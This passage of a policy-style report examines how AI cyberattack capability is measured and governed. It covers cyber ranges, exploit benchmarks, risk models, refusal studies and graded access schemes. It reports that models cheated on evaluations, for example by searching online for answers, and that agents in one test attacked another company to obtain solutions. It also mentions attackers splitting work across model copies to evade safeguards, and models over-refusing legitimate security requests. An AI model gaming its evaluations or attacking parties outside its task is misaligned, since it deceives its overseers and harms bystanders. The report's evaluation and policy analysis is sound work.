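A percentage score can also make a model's failures hard to see when a test gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit, as ExploitBench does. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI used ExploitBench in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not achieve full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks. The best models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

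### Simulated networks

Breaking into one program is only part of an attack, so some tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to link many steps together. One such range, AISI's The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network. CAISI notes that the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, that setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and that the designers deliberately left a route through.

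AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is also undefended. Zero Energy, one of several harder ranges that AISI has built since April 2026, is much closer to a well-run company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, which are the last three rows here:

| Model | Network | Successful attempts | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | None |
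| Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | None |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None, but automated protection |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | None, but automated protection |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | None, but automated protection |

Ten attempts are too few to show whether Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. At 95% confidence, six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%, and three in ten with a rate from 7% to 65%. The Zero Energy results are clearer, since 12 successes in 12 imply a true rate of at least 74% under the same conditions.

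Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The agents started without a password and had to gain administrative control of the research systems, with no planted route to follow. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

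GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. Software checked each machine for malicious activity, but there was no security team or AI to respond to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the patches released since September. Zorz explains that a misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. That mistake weakens the claim that the models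 beat the design the NCSC had reviewed. But real networks have misconfigured routers too, and the models found this one without help.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) covers three other new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

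A simulation can still be unlike anything a company would run. The security company Irregular avoids part of this problem by testing models on current commercial software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server. It also broke into the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox that would normally contain such a break-in.

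GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evasion, or avoiding detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. This score matters for the Zero Energy result because an agent has little reason to avoid detection on a network without a security team. Attackers do want help with evasion. Guru and colleagues found that 84% of the banned accounts they studied had used Claude for some form of it.

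OpenAI nevertheless classes both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level on its scale, and AISI considers that its results support this, as Constantin reports. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This classification seems to conflict with Irregular's finding, but that depends largely on what "hardened" means. AISI's network followed many recommended practices but had nobody on duty, while Irregular uses the phrase "fully hardened". Until testers agree on what a hardened target must have, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

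### Trials with people

The tests above involve agents working alone, but many attackers want AI to help them rather than replace them. Researchers can measure that help by randomly dividing people into two groups, giving both the same task, and giving only one group the AI. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure uplift for the Astra models, although it thought that a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

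What a trial measures depends on which tools its comparison group may use. If the group may use only a search engine, the trial measures the uplift from AI in general. If the group may also use last year's downloadable model, the trial measures something much closer to the new model's marginal risk. The choice of participants matters just as much, since AI might help a beginner produce a working exploit but only save an expert a few hours.

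Trials also need many people. Suppose an AI doubles participants' chance of completing a break-in from 10% to 20%. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. Recruiting and supervising 400 people takes long enough for the model to go out of date, while an agent can repeat a test overnight.

### Which stage is expensive?

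Marlock's computer manager cannot tell from a test score what to fix. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that stages of an attack that used to require much time, money or skill will require far less. They therefore propose starting by identifying those stages, then testing whether AI reduces the time, money or skill they require.

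The researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. To find the bottlenecks in each kind, the stages that slow attackers down most, they used records of real break-ins from Google's Mandiant unit and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. They then chose tests for those bottlenecks. They consider a test useful if it measures how much time the AI saves, how reliably it works, how much skill its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They compare their method to measuring inflation, with a basket of typical attacks in place of groceries.

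How much an AI adds to an attack depends on which stages it speeds up. Suppose the invented criminal's 20 hours consist of 2 hours of reconnaissance, 12 hours of finding a way in, 5 hours of moving through the network and 1 hour of copying data. An AI that did all the reconnaissance would save him 2 hours and raise his attempts from 2 a week to 2.2. An AI that cut the search for a way in from 12 hours to 2 would double his attempts to 4 a week. To get from 20 hours to 2, as in the example, he would need an AI that helps at nearly every stage.

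Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11 of 50 challenges: 6 of the 10 easiest, 4 of 28 at medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, and did not give them fundamentally new abilities. That conclusion is now out of date, since GPT-6 Astra finds zero-days in current software.

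Their criticism of other people's tests has held up better. They found that evaluators focused heavily on exploits and too little on reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a network after a break-in). Most of the best-known results of 2026 still involve exploits or networks where nobody is looking for an intruder.

The method's weak point is its cost estimates, which Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge are subjective and depend on the context. Attackers also adapt. If AI makes phishing nearly free, a group that used to search for flaws in login products may stop doing so, and a basket of attacks chosen two years ago would then be out of date.

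### Putting numbers on the risk

Murray and colleagues, from the organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, try to estimate the harm in money. They built models of nine kinds of attack, which differ in the attacker's skill, the target and the aim. One covers ransomware and another the disruption of infrastructure. Each has the same basic form:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

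This equation adds the number of attackers to the one at the beginning of the section. The chance of success depends on the steps of the attack, which Murray and colleagues take from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. If an attack has five independent steps, and an attacker has an 80% chance at four of them but only 10% at the fifth, the whole attack succeeds about 4% of the time. An AI that makes one of the easy steps always succeed raises this to about 5%, while one that raises the chance at the hard step to 50% raises it to about 20%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives navigating large codebases as a possible bottleneck of this kind.

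Murray and colleagues estimated the risk without AI from reports about past attacks and had an expert check each risk model. They mostly had to rely on opinions to estimate the effect of AI. They showed people results from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how an AI with a given score would change each number in the model. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine attacks. Language models playing the part of experts gave estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked all of these for implausible values.

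The human experts followed a procedure described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each gave a best guess and a range, discussed disagreements with the others, and then estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and calculated the total damage each time, which produced a spread of possible totals.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage. An AI that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks increased it considerably more. All four terms of the equation contributed to the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. The gains were largest in getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage, though they varied a lot within each stage.

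Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the experts' disagreements support that advice. The experts agreed much more closely on the chances of success than on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Capability tests provide evidence mainly about the chances of success, so a better benchmark would improve the part of the model on which people already agree most. It would provide little evidence about how many more criminals will start carrying out attacks.

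The language models' probability estimates resembled the experts', but their estimates of quantities were often lower, and the models expressed more confidence. The similarity is only weak confirmation, because the models learned from the same kind of published material that the experts read.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data* points out that the American nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison supports the procedure more than the numbers, because attackers, unlike reactors, adapt to new defences. Murray and colleagues argue more modestly that exact numbers let experts see where they disagree. For example, experts can challenge an estimate that AI doubles the number of ransomware attempts, whereas a statement that the risk is "elevated" is hard to dispute.

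### From a score to danger, and from a failure to safety

A high score does not by itself show that a model will cause much harm. For example, a score of 42% on ExploitGym doesn't mean that 42% of real attacks will succeed, or that attackers will attempt any. ExploitGym gives an agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it, while criminals have to find both and then find a victim with the flaw. Testers often switch off safeguards that criminals would have to get past. Criminals also have to get access to the model, avoid detection and make money from the break-in.

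High scores are still evidence of danger. The vulnerabilities Irregular found were in products that people use, and spies and extortionists did real damage in the past year with weaker models than these. Tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI, for example, limits the length of attempts and uses a simple scaffold, and an attacker has no reason to do either.

Cheating can also distort the scores. The Decoder reported that every leading model in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. In one test by OpenAI, agents attacked another company to get the answers. Testers can prevent much of this by cutting off the internet, but then an agent lacks a tool that any real attacker has. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given agents internet access for that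 reason, and restricted it after some of them acted against real people.

The absence of defenders in a simulation is also no reason to assume that well-defended networks are safe. In May 2026 AISI wrote that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten a network with far better protection in every attempt. Nobody has shown that it could beat one with an alert security team, but the earlier gap in the evidence closed within about six months. Many companies also have no security team. Marlock, with its one overworked computer manager, resembles The Last Ones more than Zero Energy.

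A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be useful to an attacker. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. A model that succeeds 4% of the time, the rate at which the invented criminal quadrupled his successes, would fail all ten attempts in about two out of three tests.

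## Is safety from misuse a property of the model or of its setting?

Developers test what a model can do, and they also test what it refuses to do. It is tempting to conclude that a model which refuses harmful requests is safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this is a mistake, at least where misuse is concerned. With a few exceptions, they write, nobody can say whether a model is safe without first describing where and how people use it. Their argument has four steps:

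1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside its text.
2. An attacker can keep those facts from the model.
3. The model therefore can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
4. The main defences against misuse therefore belong outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The danger is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all, including marketing emails. They prefer defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which also work against phishing emails written by people.

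The argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as potentially fixable. A criminal doesn't need to bypass any safeguard to get a model to write a polite email about a deadline.

### The same request from three people

Suppose the source code of Marlock Haulage's login product is public. Three people give the same file to the same model and ask it to look for security flaws: a maintainer who wants to repair them, a tester whose security firm Marlock has hired to break in before criminals do, and an intruder from a criminal group. The correct answer for all three is the same list of flaws, and under a rule based only on the text, the model must answer all of them or none.

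Their next requests may help to tell them apart. The maintainer will probably ask for a patch, but the tester will want a working exploit to prove that the flaw matters, and the intruder will want one too. Only the tester has Marlock's permission, which is in a contract that the model has not seen. The model can't rely on a user's description of the contract, because the intruder could make one up.

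*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unverified description of the user changes how models respond to security requests. Five models were given 50 tasks, with the user introduced as a student, a company's security engineer, a hired tester or someone building a benchmark. Three of the models behaved much as they did without a description. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every request that the researchers classed as risky, but its compliance with safe requests fell from 53% to between 37% and 51%. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 55% to between 21% and 51%.

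Older models could also be more likely to refuse a request when the user gave a good reason for it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the mention, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat claims of permission as a warning sign because attackers so often make false ones.

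### How much the text reveals

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Some requests for help with cyberattacks come close to being exceptions too. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of them at the security company Irregular, had experts rate requests without considering the user's stated purpose. The experts considered how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much skill it required, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often honest users would make such a request.

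Almost nobody has an honest reason to ask for help connecting to a remote computer and encrypting its system files. Another example looks like routine maintenance of a hospital's backup power, but would delay the emergency supply if the requester no longer had an account there. The problem with that request is clear without knowing who wrote it. By contrast, the experts thought that scanning a program for common flaws contributes very little to an attack. Writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more, and finding victims and running the exploits against them is nearly the whole attack. The three people looking for flaws in the login product are at the low end of this scale.

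Saebo and colleagues checked whether ratings of this kind measure anything real. For each of 430 vulnerabilities, they considered a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw exists. Security experts graded the demonstrations from 1 to 4 by how close each would bring someone to a working attack. Two models then tried to write exploits with and without a demonstration. With top-grade demonstrations, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and the other's from 21 to 26. Much of a request's danger can evidently be judged from its content, but not in every case. Pairs of experts gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration was safe or risky.

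AI services make little use of this information. Five of the seven closed models in the study refused to produce any demonstration or exploit, including the 157 demonstrations that the experts graded as lower risk. A crude rule of explaining flaws to anyone and refusing everything else would have matched the experts' line between safe and risky slightly better than any of the ten models tested.

Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals for closed models, and 99.5% of them came from the provider's filters or from the provider switching the user to another model, not from the original model itself. Some of the models might have refused anyway if the filters had let the requests through. But the caution a customer sees in a model already comes largely from its deployment setting.

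A model also can't settle the hardest case, a hired tester asking for an exploit, from the text of the request. Saebo and colleagues count every request for an exploit as one that a model should refuse, so the tester would have to do a central part of the job without the model. Linder and colleagues point out that requests to perform an attack can help defenders, who test their own systems by attacking them.

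### Deciding without knowing who is asking

A developer that can't tell who is asking can still choose a sensible rule, based on how common attackers are among the people who send a certain kind of request. Let *p* be the attackers' share, *h* the harm from answering one attacker, and *b* the benefit from answering one honest user. Refusing everybody is better than answering everybody when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

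The probability of misuse, *p*, is tiny for ordinary emails, so it makes sense to answer even though a few will be used for phishing. It is close to 1 for the request to encrypt somebody's system files. If 10 of every 1,000 people who ask about flaws in the login product are intruders, refusing all 1,000 is worthwhile only when helping an intruder does more than 99 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good.

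Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar view while correcting their essay. They had originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument. They withdrew the example because a model lacks the information to determine whether the subject consented, but they still thought it worthwhile for developers to refuse all nude images, since users would lose much less than if all emails were refused. This exposes a gap in the four steps. A model's lack of information shows that the main defence belongs elsewhere only if users would also lose too much from a refusal of the whole category.

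In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic accepts that Claude typically can't verify who is asking, and allows it to decline a request if fulfilling it would do enough harm were the user's claims false. Anthropic also prohibits a few things whatever the user's explanation, including writing malicious code that could cause significant damage.

Refusing a whole category of requests can weaken security. Saebo and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, leading models refused to help the company with critical defensive work, so it turned to open-weight models instead.

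### What agents and providers can see

An agent that carries out an attack itself gets more information than the model in the phishing example, which only writes text for someone else to use. The agent has to connect to the target, so its operator can't hide the target's address, and it receives the result of every step. The maintainer's agent has good evidence of an honest purpose if it works in the product's official code repository and has permission to change the code. But the tester's agent and the intruder's agent both connect to Marlock's login server, and nothing on the server is likely to show which of them has permission.

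An intruder can also divide the work so that no part looks like an attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that harm can emerge from individually harmless steps, and that safety training designed for single exchanges does not reliably detect this over a long task. The spies in GTG-1002 misled Claude about their purpose and split the work among several copies of it. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that a method that rates one request at a time can miss such an attack. It is therefore harder, but still possible, for an attacker to hide the facts from an agent.

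A provider can connect the separate requests that make up an attack if they pass through one account. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes the attack itself. They add that the risk of losing an account or being prosecuted might deter some attackers. A provider can also restrict an account without closing it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes an option to stop accounts that show signs of misuse from using the tool that lets Claude operate a computer. An intruder who asks about Marlock on Monday and 40 other hauliers by Friday will leave a suspicious history, although a busy testing firm's history might look similar. The provider may also notice the intruder only after Marlock has lost its contracts.

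| Who or what decides | Information available | Whom it could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| A model answering one request | The text, the code and any claims the user makes | Nobody reliably |
| An agent with tools | Also the target and the result of each step | The maintainer from the other two |
| The provider | Also the account's history and any identity checks | Often the intruder, but perhaps too late |
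| The product's maker | Its own staff and contributors | The maintainer from the other two |
| Marlock | Whom it hired, and its own login records | The tester from the intruder |

Only Marlock can confirm whether the tester has permission, and it is the only party in the table that normally has no contact with the model or the provider. In this respect the case supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A provider could ask Marlock to confirm the test, but that would change the setting rather than the model.

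### Some protection without a guarantee

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are right on some important points and wrong on others. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the deployment setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than their titles suggest, since they say explicitly that training models to refuse is not useless. They claim that defences against misuse must be primarily outside the model, whereas O'Keefe would decide case by case. For cyberattacks O'Keefe's position seems better, because it makes sense for a model to refuse to encrypt a stranger's files, but a model can't be relied on to recognise a phishing email.

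Measures in the model may help even against phishing. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) considers spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one person. It argues that limiting a model's capabilities can make it less useful for this, and that a provider could investigate users who keep producing suspicious text. An attacker might evade such measures by having another model reword the messages, but less sophisticated attackers might not manage it. The paper concludes that the most effective measures may still be those that reduce the harm after a message is sent.

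A model that can't guarantee safety may still reduce the danger, and how much depends partly on the setting. Suppose a model refuses an intruder 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent. If he can try five times, he has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. If the provider of the same model closes his account after two refusals in a row, his chance of getting an answer before that happens is 64%. He could open another account, but that takes time and may require another identity.

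In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) considers such guardrails modestly effective on models that a provider hosts, with attackers and defenders in a continuing arms race. He thinks it unclear how well the guardrails can distinguish security research from an attack. Users of open-weight models, he writes, can remove them with little loss of the model's ability. Rescorla concludes that stopping sophisticated, well-funded attackers from using AI is not practical, and that policy should concentrate on the effects of the misuse.

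However, he also says that guardrails can push these attackers towards open-weight models. They must then supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results than the best closed models produce. In July 2026 he estimated that the best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had historically lagged by around six months to a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Anthropic's June model in AISI's December tests, fits the lower end of that range. A six-month delay helps a great deal if the maintainer uses it to find and repair the flaws, but it is almost useless if Marlock doesn't install the patches.

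This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor ask for an assessment of marginal risk. In 2024 they reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. That finding is out of date now that models discover zero-days in current products, but marginal risk is still the right thing to assess. They also wanted testers to warn early if AI became able to automate a complex chain of attack. Google's November 2026 report on the Russian-speaking attackers suggests that it is too late for an early warning.

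### Checking who is asking

Grey-zone requests are harmful from some people and harmless from others. If the problem is that nobody can trust what users say about themselves, a provider could verify it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a system in which the provider defines risk categories, such as advanced cybersecurity. A classifier, a smaller AI system that labels outputs, decides whether an answer falls into one of them. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Everyday requests need no credentials, and the system refuses clearly harmful ones whatever credentials the user has.

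Wybitul suggests starting with one kind of credential, an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. If the answer to an unverified user's question clearly belonged to a risky category, the system would refuse and explain which credentials to get. In borderline cases it would answer but keep closer records. The design would also make it harder to split an attack into innocent-looking questions, because each specialised answer would trigger its own check. Several developers now run similar schemes.

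The proposal would achieve less than its title suggests, because an affiliation is poor evidence of purpose. The two undergraduates in GTG-10007, one of them a former intern at a security company, might well have passed an institutional check. A volunteer who maintains the login product in the evenings would fail it. The tester's credential would show that the tester works for a security firm, but not that Marlock agreed to the test. Attackers can also steal credentials, as the extortionists in GTG-50014 did with their victims' keys to AI services.

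The proposal also assumes that the classifier can recognise the risky categories. Classifiers that are fast and inexpensive to run may be less capable than the models they monitor, and a clever user can exploit the difference. Wybitul suggests training small modules inside the model to handle each risky subject, so that a module's activation triggers the check, but he presents this as a theoretical idea, untested in large models. He leaves open how to protect users' privacy, how to avoid unequal access, and how to keep false alarms rare.

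Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how well it works and on what the intruders would do without the model. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people who ask about the login product are intruders, and 80% of honest users and 5% of intruders can pass the check. Each honest user's benefit counts as 1 unit. The table shows the total benefit minus the total harm if helping an intruder adds 200 units of harm, and if it adds only 20 because the intruder could have downloaded a model nearly as good.

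| Policy | Honest users helped | Intruders helped, on average | Net benefit at 200 per intruder | Net benefit at 20 per intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everybody | 990 | 10 | −1,010 | 790 |
| Refuse everybody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer verified users | 792 | 0.5 | 692 | 782 |

When intruders have no good alternative to the model, the check is clearly the best policy, and it stays better than refusing everybody until about 40% of intruders can pass it. When intruders can run a nearly equal model themselves, the check does slightly worse than answering everybody, because it turns away 198 honest users to stop intruders who barely needed the help. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the release of an open-weight model can make another company's access rules less useful even if the rules stay the same.

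### Capability, access and exposure

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many criticisms of model-centred regulation compelling. It argues that harm comes from a model together with the people, organisations and systems around it, and compares this to Hurricane Katrina. After the flood, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, but run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on safeguards in the model alone, but it doesn't count against improving them.

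For AI-assisted attacks, one can divide an attempt's chance of success into three parts:

chance of success = capability × access × exposure.

Capability is the chance that an attacker using the model could break into a vulnerable target. Access is the chance that the attacker can get the model to do the work, and exposure is the chance that the target has a usable weakness and no defence that would stop the attack. The risk is the product of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero, and unchanged if capability doubles and exposure halves. A very strong model that few people can use may therefore add less danger than a weaker one that anybody can download.

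The three parts also affect one another, so the equation is only a rough guide. Exposure increases when a more capable model finds flaws that nobody knew about, or when access rules shut out the maintainer and flaws go unrepaired. An attacker refused by one provider can also go to another, so the danger depends on the strongest model the attacker can get, rather than on how well any particular model is guarded.

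No single organisation controls all three. A developer can influence what its model can do, and a provider can decide who uses it, but only the maker of the login product can write the patch, and only Marlock can install it. Once a capability is available in an open-weight model, access rules do little to keep it from a determined attacker, so most of the remaining protection has to come from reducing exposure. Rescorla would begin with the software in critical systems, such as hospitals, transport, power and water, and with widely used open-source programs that have no large company behind them. Marlock's login product belongs on that list if a few volunteers maintain it and enough other companies rely on it.

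## Who is allowed to use the strongest cyber capabilities?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can give different customers different permissions. Under graded access, most customers get a version that refuses risky security work, while customers who pass a check get a version that does more of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run such schemes. The companies are trying to distinguish between maintainers, testers and intruders, who may all send the same request.

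Applicants prove who they are and describe their work. The provider checks the evidence and assigns an access level, which relaxes some safeguards and keeps others. In return, the user accepts stricter login rules and an agreed scope of work, and usually lets the provider store conversations and check them for misuse. The provider can withdraw this access at any time.

The idea is older than these models. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which people use an AI system without ever receiving a copy, so that its developer can control what they do with it. In 2025 Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied similar thinking to cyberdefence and called it "differential access". They suggested that developers promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and withhold the most dangerous by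 default, while favouring defenders throughout.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals from the same model when they analysed malware, looked for vulnerabilities or checked that a patch worked. A smaller group that protected critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in).

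Suppose someone has published a flaw in Marlock's login product. The default model would help the maintainer find affected versions but would not write an exploit. At the second level, the model would write one to demonstrate the flaw on a test machine, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would try it on a live system. The second level still blocked password theft, hiding from defenders, and attacks on other people's systems. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to log in with a method that resists phishing.

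OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It had mainly trained the model to refuse less.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of trusted access. Daybreak Blue removed the external filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gave access to a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI measured how often each would respond to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

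| Model and level | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself had learned to refuse them. Saebo and colleagues traced nearly all the refusals in their study to filters and model switching, but when a filter acts first, nobody can see what the model would have done. OpenAI's test covers only the most sensitive work, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

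OpenAI became stricter with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers at first and warned that the safeguards would get in the way of some legitimate work. The testers included the US government, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. For users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, Astra refuses a broader range of requests than it does by default, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

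### One model under two names

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 more organisations in June.

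A week later, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, for Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch. But most customers never ask about security, so the figure could be this high even if defenders met the switch every day.

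Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers were stricter than it would like and sometimes caught harmless requests. It also began keeping all conversations with either model for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

A member of the public who gets past Fable's classifiers can use the same model as the vetted partners, so the two-form release depends on those classifiers as much as on the vetting of partners.

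### The current rules

In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced this arrangement with three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members to the highest. OpenAI describes its levels on a help page, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes Google's scheme.

| Scheme and level | Who can apply | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but normally none of this on GPT-6.2 Astra |
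| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2 for incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
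| Google, Fairwind | Organisations, for their internal security teams | Early access to new models, and special cyber models for some partners |

The volunteer who maintains the login product can apply to Anthropic with a passport and perhaps a live selfie, and should hear back in about two days. If approved, the volunteer can use Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. OpenAI might approve the volunteer for Blue, but GPT-6.2 Astra would still refuse requests as often as it does for anyone else. The companies therefore disagree about whether to give individuals their strongest models with reduced safeguards.

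The tester's firm needs Anthropic's Red Team level of access. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. Because Marlock is a client, the firm needs separate approval to use Claude for customers. Its staff must run the model themselves and give Marlock only finished results. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is causing delays.

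Anthropic forbids some uses at every level of its scheme, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system so that nobody can use it) and mass destruction of data. At least every seven days, members must also replace the keys their software uses to reach the model, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

Google checks an organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Approved organisations must track which employees use the model and may not share or sell access. Flynn (2026) reported more than 650 partners in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations in June, before individuals could apply for Mythos. OpenAI gave no total when it expanded Daybreak in August.

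### How long is the head start?

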